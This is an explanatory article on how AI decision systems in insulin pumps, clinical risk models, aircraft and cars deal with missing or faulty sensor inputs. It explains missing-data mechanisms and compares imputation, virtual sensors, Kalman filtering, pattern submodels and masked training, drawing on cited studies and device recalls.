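# How AI decision systems cope with missing data and failed sensors

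## How inputs fail and what a system can do about it

AI decision systems in medicine, aviation and driving turn measurements into advice or action. A hospital model estimates a patient's risk from blood tests and vital signs, a driver-assistance system brakes based on camera and radar data, and an autopilot holds speed and height using pressure readings. Some of these inputs will eventually be missing or wrong. Statisticians and engineers have several ways to handle this, most of them older than the AI systems that now depend on them.

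In an automated insulin pump, for example, the dosing algorithm depends almost entirely on one sensor under the skin, which estimates the wearer's glucose every few minutes. The algorithm calculates an insulin dose from the estimate, and the pump delivers it. Too much insulin drives blood glucose dangerously low, and too little lets it climb.

### Three failures of one sensor

Sometimes a sensor gives no reading, which may be because it is still warming up or its radio link has dropped. *Fuzzy Fault Detection and Band-Conditioned Data Quality Assessment for Sensor Streams* (Gaitán-Guerrero, Martínez-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 days of glucose monitoring in one adult with type 1 diabetes, 31 of which had no readings at all. The record does not show whether a given gap began in the sensor or in the software that fetched its data, since both leave the same blank. Such a gap is a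 *missing input*, a value that the system expects and registers as absent, so the algorithm can at least act on its absence.

A stuck sensor is harder to deal with. It keeps sending, say, 110 milligrams per decilitre while the wearer's glucose falls, and every message has the right format and a healthy-looking value. A *faulty input* is a value that arrives but is wrong, and drifting, spiking and obscured sensors produce them too. Software can catch some of them. Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues give each run of identical readings a suspicion score that rises as the run lengthens, and they compare timestamps first so that one measurement fetched twice does not count as two. Software can then discard a reading it has flagged as stuck, which leaves the algorithm with a missing input.

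The worst failure is a wrong reading that looks right. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026) describes FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that gave readings lower than the wearer's actual glucose. By 7 January 2026 the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Those figures cover all users of the affected sensors, including people who choose their own doses from the readings, so they do not measure the risk in automated pumps.

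Altnickel's *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (2026) is a case report on a ten-year-old boy with an automated insulin pump. Pressure on his glucose sensor, as when a sleeper lies on it, produced a falsely low reading. The algorithm cut or suspended insulin, and his glucose then rose. Over 14 days his carers gave 18 manual correction doses. Altnickel offers the pattern only as a hypothesis from a single case, but each step is what one would expect from an algorithm that responds properly to a false reading. A sensor that reads too high causes the opposite harm by prompting too much insulin, as *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* explains. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* (2024) concerned this error in other batches of the same sensor.

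A *silent fault* is a faulty input that nothing in the system has flagged. Whether a fault is silent depends on the whole system as well as the sensor. A falsely low glucose reading is silent in a device without checks, but a device that can compare it with a second measurement may detect it. Silent faults also affect the summaries that doctors use. When Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues processed the most corrupted day in their record, the estimated time below the target glucose range fell from 16% to 3%. They had no reference measurement to check the repair against, and their method gave the new figure a reliability of only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

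### Why values go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that removed values from a dataset. The answer depends on how that process, which statisticians now call the *missingness mechanism*, relates to the values themselves. To describe the mechanism, statisticians attach a *mask* to each record, a list with a one for each input that is present and a zero for each that is missing. (Some swap the digits.) If a patient's record has pulse and temperature but not blood pressure, its mask is 1, 1, 0.

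Values are *missing completely at random* when the probability of each pattern of missing values does not depend on any of the data, observed or missing. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* gives the example of a hospital laboratory whose backlog leaves some samples unmeasured. A loose connector in a car that drops one camera frame in a thousand, whatever is in front of the camera, would be another example.

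The name *missing at random* has confused many researchers because it covers cases in which the chance of a gap depends on the data, but only on the part that is present. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that the missing values may differ systematically from the recorded ones, provided that other recorded variables fully explain the difference. For example, sicker patients have more blood tests. If the recorded signs of illness fully account for who was tested, the absent results are missing at random. Or suppose that a car's radar switches off when its housing overheats, and that the car logs the housing temperature. At any one temperature, the distances the radar failed to measure then have the same average as those it measured.

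Values are *missing not at random* when their absence depends on what they would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory result that is missing from a patient's file because it was normal. *Missing Data in Signal Processing & Machine Learning* (Hippert-Ferrer, Sportisse and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sensor that fails to report values above a threshold. A car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can behave this way because an object beyond its range returns no usable echo. The missing distances are therefore the long ones, and a program that replaced them with the average distance would report an obstacle on a clear road.

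With X for the inputs and M for the mask, data are missing completely at random when P(M | X) = P(M), at random when P(M | X) = P(M | observed part of X), and not at random otherwise.

The online textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with the whole classification. The idea is his, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that his 1976 paper defines missing at random (MAR) without mentioning the term missing completely at random (MCAR). They also found that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred in a data set, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could occur. The stricter version seems the relevant one for a system in daily use, since next month's patients will have gaps in their data that the training records did not have.

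In practice, the mechanism that causes data to be missing is seldom known. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* describes clinical records as often mixing several mechanisms. It cites a review of 46 studies of gap-filling in health records, in which the most common simulation, at 63%, was of values missing completely at random, the simplest and least realistic case. A data set can provide evidence against that assumption, but it cannot by itself distinguish between the other two mechanisms, because the values needed to tell them apart are missing.

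### What to predict when an input is missing

Rubin was concerned with sound inferences about the parameters of a statistical model. A decision system has a different job. It needs the best available forecast of an outcome Y, such as severe injury, from whatever inputs it has at the moment. The target is

E[Y | observed inputs, mask]

The forecast is the average outcome over all cases with the same inputs missing and the same values for the rest. For a yes-or-no outcome, this average is a probability. No other forecast from the same information has a smaller expected squared error.

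The mask belongs in that expression because a missing value can be evidence. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who needs to know whether a trauma patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so a blank makes brain injury more likely. In the paper's data on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, 99 of the 557 patients with an entry for low blood oxygen, whether yes or no, had severe injuries (18%), compared with 48 of the 121 without an entry (40%). Catoire and colleagues note that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look stable, which on its own would make severe injuries less common among patients without an entry. The meaning of a blank therefore has to be learned from data, and it can change when staff habits change.

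How much a model gains from the mask is less clear. On the same patients, Catoire and colleagues compared a set of separate models, one for each pattern of gaps, with a method that filled the gaps and ignored the mask. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The separate models scored 0.165 and the gap-filling method 0.228. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, so forecasting 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170, only slightly worse than the separate models. A third method, which filled the gaps and also used the mask, scored worst, at 0.299. Catoire and colleagues attribute this to a model too simple to combine the filled-in values and the mask properly.

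Losing an input also changes the proper use of the inputs that remain. Suppose that the outcome is a weighted sum of two inputs, b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, plus a constant and some noise, and that X₂ is missing. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution and the gap itself carries no information, the best weight on X₁ changes from b₁ to

b₁ + b₂ × cov(X₁, X₂) / var(X₁)

The added term is the old weight on X₂ multiplied by the average change in X₂ for each unit of change in X₁. If the two inputs are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the weight on X₁ does not change. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) proves the general form for any number of inputs.

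*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) points out that each mask can therefore need its own formula, and that d inputs have 2^d possible masks. Ten inputs give 1,024 masks, but thirty give more than a billion, and no hospital has enough patients to fit a separate model to each of those.

### Missing in training and missing in use

Data can be missing from the records developers use to train a model or from the inputs the model receives once deployed. During training, developers have time to drop incomplete records or apply multiple imputation, which means filling each gap several times with plausible values and pooling the results. They can also test the model before anyone relies on it.

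When data are missing while a system is in use, the gap affects a decision about one patient or one stretch of road. That case cannot be dropped like an incomplete training record, and the decision may be due within seconds. Catoire and colleagues add that standard multiple imputation generally does not work for a single new case with missing inputs, so developers need a separate procedure for it. Gaps in use are the safety problem because an error in handling them directly affects a dose or a braking manoeuvre, whereas an error in handling training gaps makes the model somewhat worse and good testing may expose it. The two are connected, since a model trained on one pattern of gaps may have to work with another.

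### Stopping and carrying on

How a system should respond to a lost input depends partly on whether it can stop safely. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state after a fault; for example, a factory press halts if the sensor on its guard fails. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance.

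An aircraft in flight must be fail-operational in everything that keeps it flying, because it cannot immediately reach a safe state. The crew must control it, find an airport and land, which may take hours over an ocean. Individual parts of the aircraft can still be fail-safe. For example, an autopilot can disconnect when its data go bad, but this is safe only if the pilots can fly with the instruments they have left. A car, by contrast, can usually stop. In automated driving, the stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip is called the *minimal risk condition*. The risk is only minimized, because a stopped car may still be in danger.

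### Four answers and what divides them

Statisticians and clinical modellers tend to favour *imputation*, which replaces each missing value with an estimate so that the model receives a full set of inputs and can run as designed.

Machine-learning researchers more often train the model to decide without the missing input. In *masked training*, they hide inputs at random, sometimes a whole *modality* (one kind of input, such as camera images or electrocardiograms), so that the model learns to decide using the rest.

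Aviation engineers rely on *redundancy*, which means having more than one independent way to obtain the same quantity, and they cross-check the sources to detect a faulty one. Independence matters as much as the number of sources, because a *common-cause failure*, such as ice blocking several airspeed probes at once, disables the backups along with the original.

Medical-device regulators and functional-safety engineers, who design for equipment failure, tend to want a system to scale back according to a plan. It switches to a *degraded mode* with less capability, often under a simpler *fallback controller*, and goes to a safe state if even that is too risky.

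Real systems combine these methods. An insulin pump might use an estimate to bridge a short gap in readings, then return to a preset rate of insulin if the gap lasts. An airliner can have both spare sensors and a simpler way of flying for when the spares disagree. Systems differ in which method they rely on when the others fail.

People who prefer different ways of handling failed inputs mostly disagree about four questions. The first is whether inputs go missing in use as they did in training. Imputation and masked training both learn from past data, so either can fail if the way inputs go missing changes. The second is whether a system can tell that its input is wrong, because an estimate can replace a bad value only after somebody or something has recognised it as bad. The third is whether a person can take over in time, since many fallback plans end with a pilot, a driver or a patient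 in charge. The fourth is whether stopping is safe. An insulin pump can stop safely only for a while. Newsroom America (2026), in *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms*, reports a recall of pumps that falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user responded, with 1,248 serious injuries by 28 October 2026.

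## The case for estimating the missing value

Imputation lets a hospital keep using a model it has already tested. Most clinical risk models are formulas that need a number for every input and give no result if one is missing. Retraining the model to work without that input would mean finding data, fitting new weights and testing the model again, and a hospital that took its model from a journal may not have the data to do this.

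*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that forecast a surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after the operation. The record system at University Medical Center Utrecht calculated the risk while the patient was under anaesthesia and could not supply missing information about smoking or past sickness. The type of operation was often missing too, because the record held it only as free text, so the system estimated it from the surgical department, such as vascular surgery or gynaecology. Kappen and colleagues prefer such estimates to dropping the input from the formula or filling in the overall average.

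A user can also inspect an estimate. If the screen shows a filled-in cholesterol value, a doctor can compare it with what she knows about the patient, enter a better figure or order the test. However, the model's earlier validation only partly applies. If that validation used measured inputs, someone still has to test the model on a mixture of measurements and estimates.

### From the last reading to generative models

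The simplest method is to keep using the last reading until a new one arrives. The software has to store only that reading and, preferably, the time it was taken. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* uses this method to test a model of kidney failure, because clinicians often rely on earlier results when new ones are unavailable. The method works well for quantities that change little while readings are missing.

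Glucose can change quickly, so a held reading can soon be wrong. Suppose a sensor reads 110 milligrams per decilitre and then loses its radio link while the wearer's glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre a minute. After 20 minutes the true value is 70, at the edge of the low range, but a pump that holds the last reading is still calculating doses for 110. A program that also stored the rate of fall could extrapolate to 70. After 40 minutes, though, the same method would give 30, a life-threatening level, even if the wearer had eaten in the meantime. Held and extrapolated values therefore both need an expiry time. Without one, a missing input becomes a faulty one, because the dosing algorithm has no way to distinguish a held value from the output of a stuck sensor. A briefly held sensor value contributed to the Qantas Flight 72 accident in 2008.

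*Mean imputation* replaces a missing value with the average of that input in earlier patients, so the software needs to store one number per input. Developers often prefer the median for skewed measurements and the most common category for inputs such as blood type. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) studies a model that repeatedly updates a patient's risk of bloodstream infection from a central line, and calculates a separate median or most common category for each time point.

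Filling a gap with the average ignores everything else in the patient's record. *Regression imputation* instead predicts the missing input from the others. In its simplest form, the software stores one equation for each input that may be missing. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) recommend this method in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* for models that will be used on future patients, because handling a new case then requires neither the original patients' data nor any refitting. They add that developers must leave the outcome out of the imputation equation when they fill each gap with a single predicted value, but must include it when they fill gaps with random draws.

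A single equation fails if one of its own inputs is missing as well. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, one set of stored numbers covers every combination of gaps:

estimate = μₘ + Σₘₒ Σₒₒ⁻¹ (xₒ − μₒ)

Here μ holds the averages, Σ the variances and covariances, and x the patient's values, while m marks the missing inputs and o the observed ones. Debray, in *Imputation via Joint Modelling*, describes the estimate as the average plus an adjustment, which is close to zero when the inputs are nearly unrelated. Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, list 18 patient variables, so their version needs to store only 18 averages and 171 variances and covariances. Those 189 numbers replace a separate equation for each of more than 260,000 possible patterns of missing inputs.

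*Multiple imputation by chained equations*, or MICE, produces several estimates for each missing value. The software first fills every gap with a rough guess. It then takes one incomplete input at a time, fits a regression of that input on all the others, and replaces that input's guesses with random draws that reflect the regression's uncertainty. After several rounds it has one completed data set, and it repeats the whole procedure until it has, say, five data sets.

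Mi and colleagues explain why standard MICE is awkward to use for a single new patient. The software adds the patient to the development data, refits the imputation models, creates the completed data sets and refits the outcome model on each. It also has to impute the new patient's outcome, which is unknown. The hospital must therefore keep the full development data in secure storage and wait for the computation. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, proposes a lighter version that saves the fitted imputation models and applies them to each new patient, so the software stores equations instead of patient records.

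Regression equations usually miss curved relationships, or ones that differ between groups of patients, unless a developer writes them in. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can learn them from the data. The older program missForest used random forests to fill gaps but could not handle new cases. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted it to do so in *missForestPredict*. Their program first fills every gap with an average or most common category. It then trains a forest to predict each input from the others, updates the estimates, and repeats these two steps until the error stops falling.

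To fill the gaps in a new case, the program needs the starting values and every forest from every cycle, which it applies in the original order. Ten inputs and five cycles require fifty forests, each with 500 trees by default. The program normally trains a forest for every input, including those with no gaps in the training data, so it can also estimate a measurement that first goes missing in use. Albu and colleagues tested it on eight simulated data sets, in 48 scenarios, and on eight public data sets. They found that it was competitive with the alternatives and had short computing times. Their comparison covers values that go missing by the same mechanism in training and in use.

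Newer methods use generative neural networks. Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues list generative adversarial networks, autoencoders and diffusion models. Developers build a diffusion model for time series by adding random noise to known stretches of a record and training a network to remove it. The software then fills a gap with pure noise, which the network removes in many small steps, guided by the surrounding readings. Repeating this with new noise gives another plausible set of values for the gap. The software has to store the trained network and a recent window of readings, and it may need many passes through the network for each set of values, which is a drawback when a decision is due within seconds.

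With any method, a gap in a live stream is harder to fill than one in a stored record, because the later readings do not exist yet. In one of its external data sets, the kidney study filled missing glucose results from both earlier and later entries. This is possible in research but not at the bedside, so a developer who wants to know how an imputer will perform live has to test it using only the readings from before each gap.

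### Virtual sensors

Engineers often have a physical equation that links the missing quantity to others. A *virtual sensor* is software that calculates a quantity from other measurements. An airliner, for example, normally gets its airspeed from pitot tubes, which face forward and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice blocks them, some airliners, including the Boeing 787, can show a *synthetic airspeed* calculated from the angle at which the wings meet the air (the angle of attack) and other data.

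In steady, level flight the lift from the wings equals the aircraft's weight. Lift depends on speed and angle of attack, so one can solve for the speed:

V = √(2W / (ρ S C))

W is the aircraft's weight, S its wing area and ρ the air density. C is the lift coefficient, which engineers tabulate for each angle of attack and flap setting. Using the standard sea-level density for ρ gives V on nearly the same scale as the pilot's airspeed display. The calculation doesn't use the pitot tubes, but it is affected by errors in the weight. If the weight entered is 10% too low, the calculated speed is about 5% too low, or 13 knots at 250 knots.

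The calculation can also feed a *Kalman filter*, a method from 1960 that updates an estimate over time together with a variance for its error. Suppose that a filter runs once a second on the airspeed v, with variance P. It first predicts the new speed from the old one and the acceleration a that the aircraft's motion sensors measure over the time step Δt:

v⁻ = v + aΔt, P⁻ = P + Q

Q is the *process noise*, the uncertainty that each step adds. Here it stands mostly for changes in the wind, which alter the airspeed in ways that the motion sensors do not fully capture. The filter then corrects the prediction using the pitot reading z, whose error has variance R:

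K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), v = v⁻ + K(z − v⁻), P = (1 − K)P⁻

For illustration, let Q be 1 and R be 2, in knots squared. P then settles into a cycle in which each prediction raises it to 2 and each correction, with K at one half, brings it back to 1. After a correction, the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1 knot.

If the pitot reading disappears, the filter skips the correction and keeps predicting, so P grows by Q every second. After 8 seconds P is 9, which means a typical error of 3 knots, and after 99 seconds it is 100, which means a typical error of 10 knots. The estimate still gets worse over time, as the held glucose value did, but P tracks its likely error, and designers can set the autopilot to stop using the estimate when P passes a chosen limit.

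Synthetic airspeed can replace the lost reading. If its error variance is 20, the filter resumes its corrections and P levels off at 4, a typical error of 2 knots. That figure is too optimistic because the equations treat measurement errors as independent from one second to the next, whereas a wrong weight shifts every synthetic reading in the same direction. The 13-knot error from a misentered weight is more than six times the filter's 2-knot estimate. The filter also keeps using the pitot reading if it has a silent fault.

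### What goes wrong with a single estimate

Even an unbiased estimate can produce a biased forecast. For example, two inputs, X₁ and X₂, might each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. If X₁ is 1 and X₂ is missing, the best estimate of X₂ is 0.8, and the variance of X₂ around that estimate is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

Now suppose the model squares X₂. Given the estimate, it forecasts 0.8² = 0.64. The average of X₂² over all the values X₂ might have is the square of the mean plus the variance, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. The forecast is therefore 36% too low, even though no better estimate of X₂ was possible.

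*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* gives bounds on the error, which is roughly half the curvature (second derivative) of the model's formula multiplied by the variance of the missing value. The square has a curvature of 2, so here the rule gives exactly the missing 0.36. A linear formula has no curvature and so no such error, as long as the estimate is the true average given everything observed. Many clinical models convert a linear score to a probability through a curve, so estimates can bias the probability even when the score is right on average.

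A single estimate can also hide a dangerous possibility. If values of X₂ above 2 call for urgent treatment, an estimate of 0.8 looks safe. But the standard deviation is 0.6, so 2 is only two standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2.3%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm at stake, and a user who sees only 0.8 cannot judge it.

Supporters of imputation reply that the software can draw many values from the normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36 instead of inserting 0.8. It then runs the existing model, unchanged, on each value and averages the results. The average approaches 1.00, and about 2.3% of the draws exceed 2. Five draws may be enough to estimate an average risk, but they are too few to find rare dangers reliably. With five, there is an 89% chance that none exceeds 2, and even with 100 the chance is 10%.

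The COVID-19 study used five draws for each missing value and suggests giving doctors both the average of the resulting risks and their range. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* applies random draws to SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk calculator, with data from 359 women at a gynaecology department in Bern. Some inputs to such calculators require a blood test, which a clinic may not run on any of its patients. The draws produce a distribution of risk for each woman, which the paper offers as a first indication, not as a substitute for the full calculation.

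The benefit of the draws for ordinary risk forecasts is less certain. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for researchers, cites work by Sisk and colleagues in which single imputation could perform well, but multiple imputation was more consistent and stable. Draws also depend on the assumptions of the model that generates them. If values are missing not at random and the imputation model ignores this, the draws may cluster around the wrong value.

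### Why a crude estimate can be enough

A developer who can retrain the prediction model has another way to remove the bias. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* proves that almost any method of filling gaps, even an inaccurate one, can lead to the best possible forecast if a flexible enough model is then trained on the filled-in data.

Suppose a model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and the software fills in 0 whenever X₂ is missing. On a graph of the two inputs, all the incomplete cases lie on the line X₂ = 0. A measured value of a continuous quantity is almost never exactly 0, so a case on that line almost certainly has a missing value. A flexible model can learn one rule for the line and another for the rest of the graph. The 0 then serves as a code for "missing", so it does not matter how far it is from the true value.

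With more inputs, each mask has its own line, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. The proof shows that for almost all smooth filling rules, these overlap so little that the model can still distinguish the masks. One exception is a rule that fills whichever of two inputs is missing with a copy of the other. All cases with one gap then fall on the diagonal X₁ = X₂, so the model cannot determine which input was measured.

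The theorem requires continuous inputs with finite variance, so it does not directly cover yes-or-no inputs such as smoking. The outcome must be a function of the complete inputs plus noise that averages zero for any given mask and observed values. The model's error must fall to the lowest possible level as the training data grow without limit. The missingness mechanism can be anything, including missing not at random, but it must be the same in training and in use. The model must also be trained on filled-in data, so the theorem does not justify feeding estimates into a model already trained on complete records, which is the use that makes imputation so convenient.

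The rule the model has to learn may also be discontinuous. In the squared example, the expected outcome is 0.64 for a patient whose X₂ was measured at 0.8, but 1.00 for a patient whose X₂ was estimated at 0.8. After imputation their inputs are identical. The best rule therefore equals 1.00 exactly on the line of estimated values and about 0.64 right beside it. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that filling gaps with the conditional average makes such jumps unavoidable unless the original formula was already optimal on the estimates or complete cases never occur in some region. Learning a function with jumps generally takes more data than learning a smooth one.

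The jumps did little harm in their simulations, which used 50 inputs, deleted half of all values and trained on 100,000 cases. A neural network trained on ideal estimates came close to the best possible forecast in every setting, even though it can represent only continuous functions. Applying the true formula to the same estimates worked nearly as well, except where the formula curved sharply and the inputs were weakly correlated. But ideal estimates require knowing the true distribution, which no hospital does. Giving the network the mask as well markedly improved its forecasts when the estimates came from ordinary mean or MICE imputation and the gaps depended on the hidden values. In the trauma study by Catoire and colleagues, which used a simpler model and far fewer cases, the mask made forecasts worse.

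### Real-time imputation in clinical risk models

Nijman and colleagues tested what happens when a doctor needs a cardiovascular risk estimate immediately but some inputs are missing. They used the records of 12,616 patients in one Utrecht cohort. For each patient, they fitted the risk model and the imputation method to everyone else, hid some of the patient's values, filled the gaps and calculated the risk. The researchers had first imputed the values already missing from 2,028 of the records, so a small part of the data they treated as true was itself estimated.

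They compared mean imputation with the joint normal method described above. One version of the joint method used only the risk model's inputs, and a second added variables the model does not use, such as LDL cholesterol and kidney function. To test how well the methods transfer between patient groups, they also took the averages and covariances from a different Utrecht cohort of 3,880 patients, alone or combined with 1,500 patients from the main cohort.

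The table shows results with five inputs missing: total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and use of blood-pressure drugs. Score error is the average squared difference between the risk score with estimated inputs and the score with the original ones. The c-statistic is the probability that the model ranks two patients in the right order. It was 0.705 with no inputs missing. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the average observed risk, and is ideally 0.

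| Source of averages and covariances | Imputation method | Score error | C-statistic | Calibration-in-the-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cohort | Mean | 0.130 | 0.680 | 0.058 |
| Same cohort | Joint, with extra variables | 0.101 | 0.696 | 0.037 |
| Other cohort | Mean | 0.193 | 0.680 | 0.309 |
| Other cohort | Joint, with extra variables | 0.159 | 0.684 | 0.260 |
| Other cohort plus 1,500 local patients | Mean | 0.168 | 0.679 | 0.242 |
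| Other cohort plus 1,500 local patients | Joint, with extra variables | 0.133 | 0.685 | 0.168 |

In the same cohort, the joint method with extra variables cut the score error by 22%. Without them it cut the error by only 3%, to 0.126, so nearly all the gain came from information the risk model had left out. This makes sense because a developer choosing inputs for a risk model drops one of two closely related measurements as redundant, and the dropped measurement is then the best guide to the kept one when the kept one is missing.

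The choice of cohort mattered more than the choice of method. With data from the other cohort, even the better method had a larger score error than mean imputation with local data, and its average risks were much further off. A likely reason is that the cohorts differed greatly. For example, 66% of patients in the main cohort took blood-pressure drugs, against 18% in the other, so filling a gap with the other cohort's average would usually understate their use. Nijman and colleagues recommend updating the imputation model whenever a hospital adopts it. In a further test, both the risk model and the imputation data came from elsewhere, and mean imputation had the best calibration-in-the-large of the three methods.

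Better estimates could add little for these patients, because age and sex alone gave a c-statistic of 0.679. When five inputs were filled with their averages, the model ranked patients about as well as age and sex would. When the researchers hid age and sex instead, which they admit is unrealistic, the c-statistic fell to 0.61 with mean imputation and 0.67 with the joint method and extra variables. Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022), who also studied cardiovascular models, found in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* that filling gaps with the median did about as well as more complex methods unless the most important input, age, was missing. A hospital may gain little from more complex methods if its model relies mainly on one or two inputs that every record contains.

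Nijman and colleagues used single estimates because these are quick to compute, easy to reproduce and visible to the doctor. They acknowledge that multiple draws may give more accurate predictions in models with a curved link between score and risk. In a related abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), the Utrecht group also checked the uncertainty of the estimates. In simulations on 3,880 patients, the 95% intervals around the joint method's estimates contained the true value 95% of the time.

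In *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024), Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues showed 17 clinicians three versions of a decision-support screen: one with missing data and no risk estimate, one with imputed values and the resulting risk, and one with complete data. The clinicians found the imputed values reasonable but were uncomfortable with the risk calculated from them, and they judged its confidence intervals too wide for reliable decisions. They saw more use for the method in teaching and research. Hiding the intervals might have made the clinicians more comfortable, but it would not have improved the estimates. A wide interval is a good reason for a doctor to order the missing test if there is time.

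## The case for training the model to decide without the input

The clinicians who tried Haitjema and colleagues' decision-support screens were uncomfortable with a risk calculated from values that nobody had measured. Developers can avoid using such values by training the model to decide from whatever inputs are available. The model then never acts on an invented value, and it has handled missing inputs many times in training before anyone relies on it.

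The argument is strongest for images and other large inputs. Filling in a missing blood test result means estimating one number, but filling in a lost lidar scan means estimating thousands of distances, most of which don't affect whether the car should brake. A model trained without the scan only has to learn to make that decision from the remaining inputs.

### A separate model for each pattern

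The most direct method is to fit one model for each pattern of missing inputs, using only the inputs available in that pattern. Statisticians call these models *pattern submodels*. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible patterns, including the one with no gaps. A hospital will have many patients for a few of these patterns and hardly any for the rest.

Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, avoid fitting each submodel from scratch. They worked with STRATIFY, a model that uses 13 inputs to identify emergency patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home. Four of the inputs, including age, are always in the hospital's records. If one, two or three of the other nine are missing, there are 9 + 36 + 84 = 129 possible patterns of missing data.

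STRATIFY multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. When some inputs are missing, their share of the total is unknown. Sun and colleagues take a set of local patient records, calculate that share for each patient, and fit a regression that predicts it from the inputs that remain. They then add the regression's weights to the original ones:

new weights = b_W + (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀV b_V

W holds the local patients' values for the inputs that are still available, and V holds their values for the missing ones. b_W and b_V are the original weights on the two groups. When each group has one input, the added term is the correction given earlier, b₂ × cov(X₁, X₂) / var(X₁).

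A hospital can derive the submodels from the published weights and its own records of the inputs, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Gaps in those records still require multiple imputation, but the developers can do this in advance. When a new patient arrives, the software selects the submodel that matches the patient's missing inputs and calculates one weighted sum. This simplicity matters because IT teams at several emergency departments confirmed that their record systems could not easily run more sophisticated kinds of imputation.

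At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 1,434 of 3,970 patients (36%) lacked at least one input. Of the 129 submodels, 80 met the researchers' standard for identifying low-risk patients, which covered 864 of the 1,434. The other 570 would still get no score. The 80 submodels had c-statistics between 0.60 and 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the full model, so the missing inputs reduced accuracy very little. But the full model was itself not much better than chance, which would score 0.5. In the test data, about one in ten of the patients it placed in its lowest-risk group had a serious event within 30 days.

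Sun and colleagues also show that their submodels give almost the same risks as linear imputation. Both methods predict the missing inputs from the available ones, but the submodel builds that prediction into its weights. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, using a submodel instead of imputation mainly changes what the doctor sees and what the software has to run. The forecasts can differ more when the formula is nonlinear.

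### Trees that route around a gap

A decision tree tests one input at a time and sends each case down a branch based on the result. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees, learns a default branch for missing values at each test. During training, it tries both branches for the cases missing that input and keeps the one that gives the smaller error. Other programs treat "missing" as its own category, so a tree can test whether a medical result exists. Both approaches avoid estimating the missing value and can use its absence as information about the patient.

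Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, go further and train the model to ask for missing inputs as rarely as possible. Training minimizes

expected error + α × ρ

where ρ is the proportion of cases in which the model needs a value that is missing. The developer chooses α, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a lower ρ.

One example is a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. When trained for accuracy alone, the tree first checks the size of the hippocampus on an MRI scan, which 77% of the patients never had. Its AUC (another name for the c-statistic) is 0.74. An alternative tree starts with a short cognitive test and checks the scan only when the test score is low. This tree never needs a missing value, and its AUC is 0.73. Doctors had presumably not scanned most people who showed no signs of impairment, and the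 test alone was enough to classify them.

A linear model cannot avoid a missing input in this way because it uses every input for every patient. Stempfle and colleagues instead increase the penalty on an input's weight in proportion to how often the input is missing, so the model tends to drop inputs that are seldom available. Across their data sets, the confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped with those of ordinary models in nearly all cases, while reliance on missing values fell, sometimes from 100% to zero. The method assumes that inputs go missing in the same pattern in use as in training. If a clinic stopped scanning patients with low test scores, the tree could still need a scan for those patients and not have one.

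### Masked training step by step

A neural network can learn to handle many patterns with one set of weights. Masked training usually has five steps:

1. Take a training case with its inputs and its known outcome.
2. Draw a mask at random, without regard to the inputs or the outcome.
3. Replace every input that has a zero in the mask with a fixed number, called the *placeholder*.
4. Run the model on the altered inputs and compute the loss, which measures how far its forecast is from the true outcome.
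5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, then repeat with other cases and new masks.

Once the model is in use, the software inserts the same placeholder wherever an input is missing.

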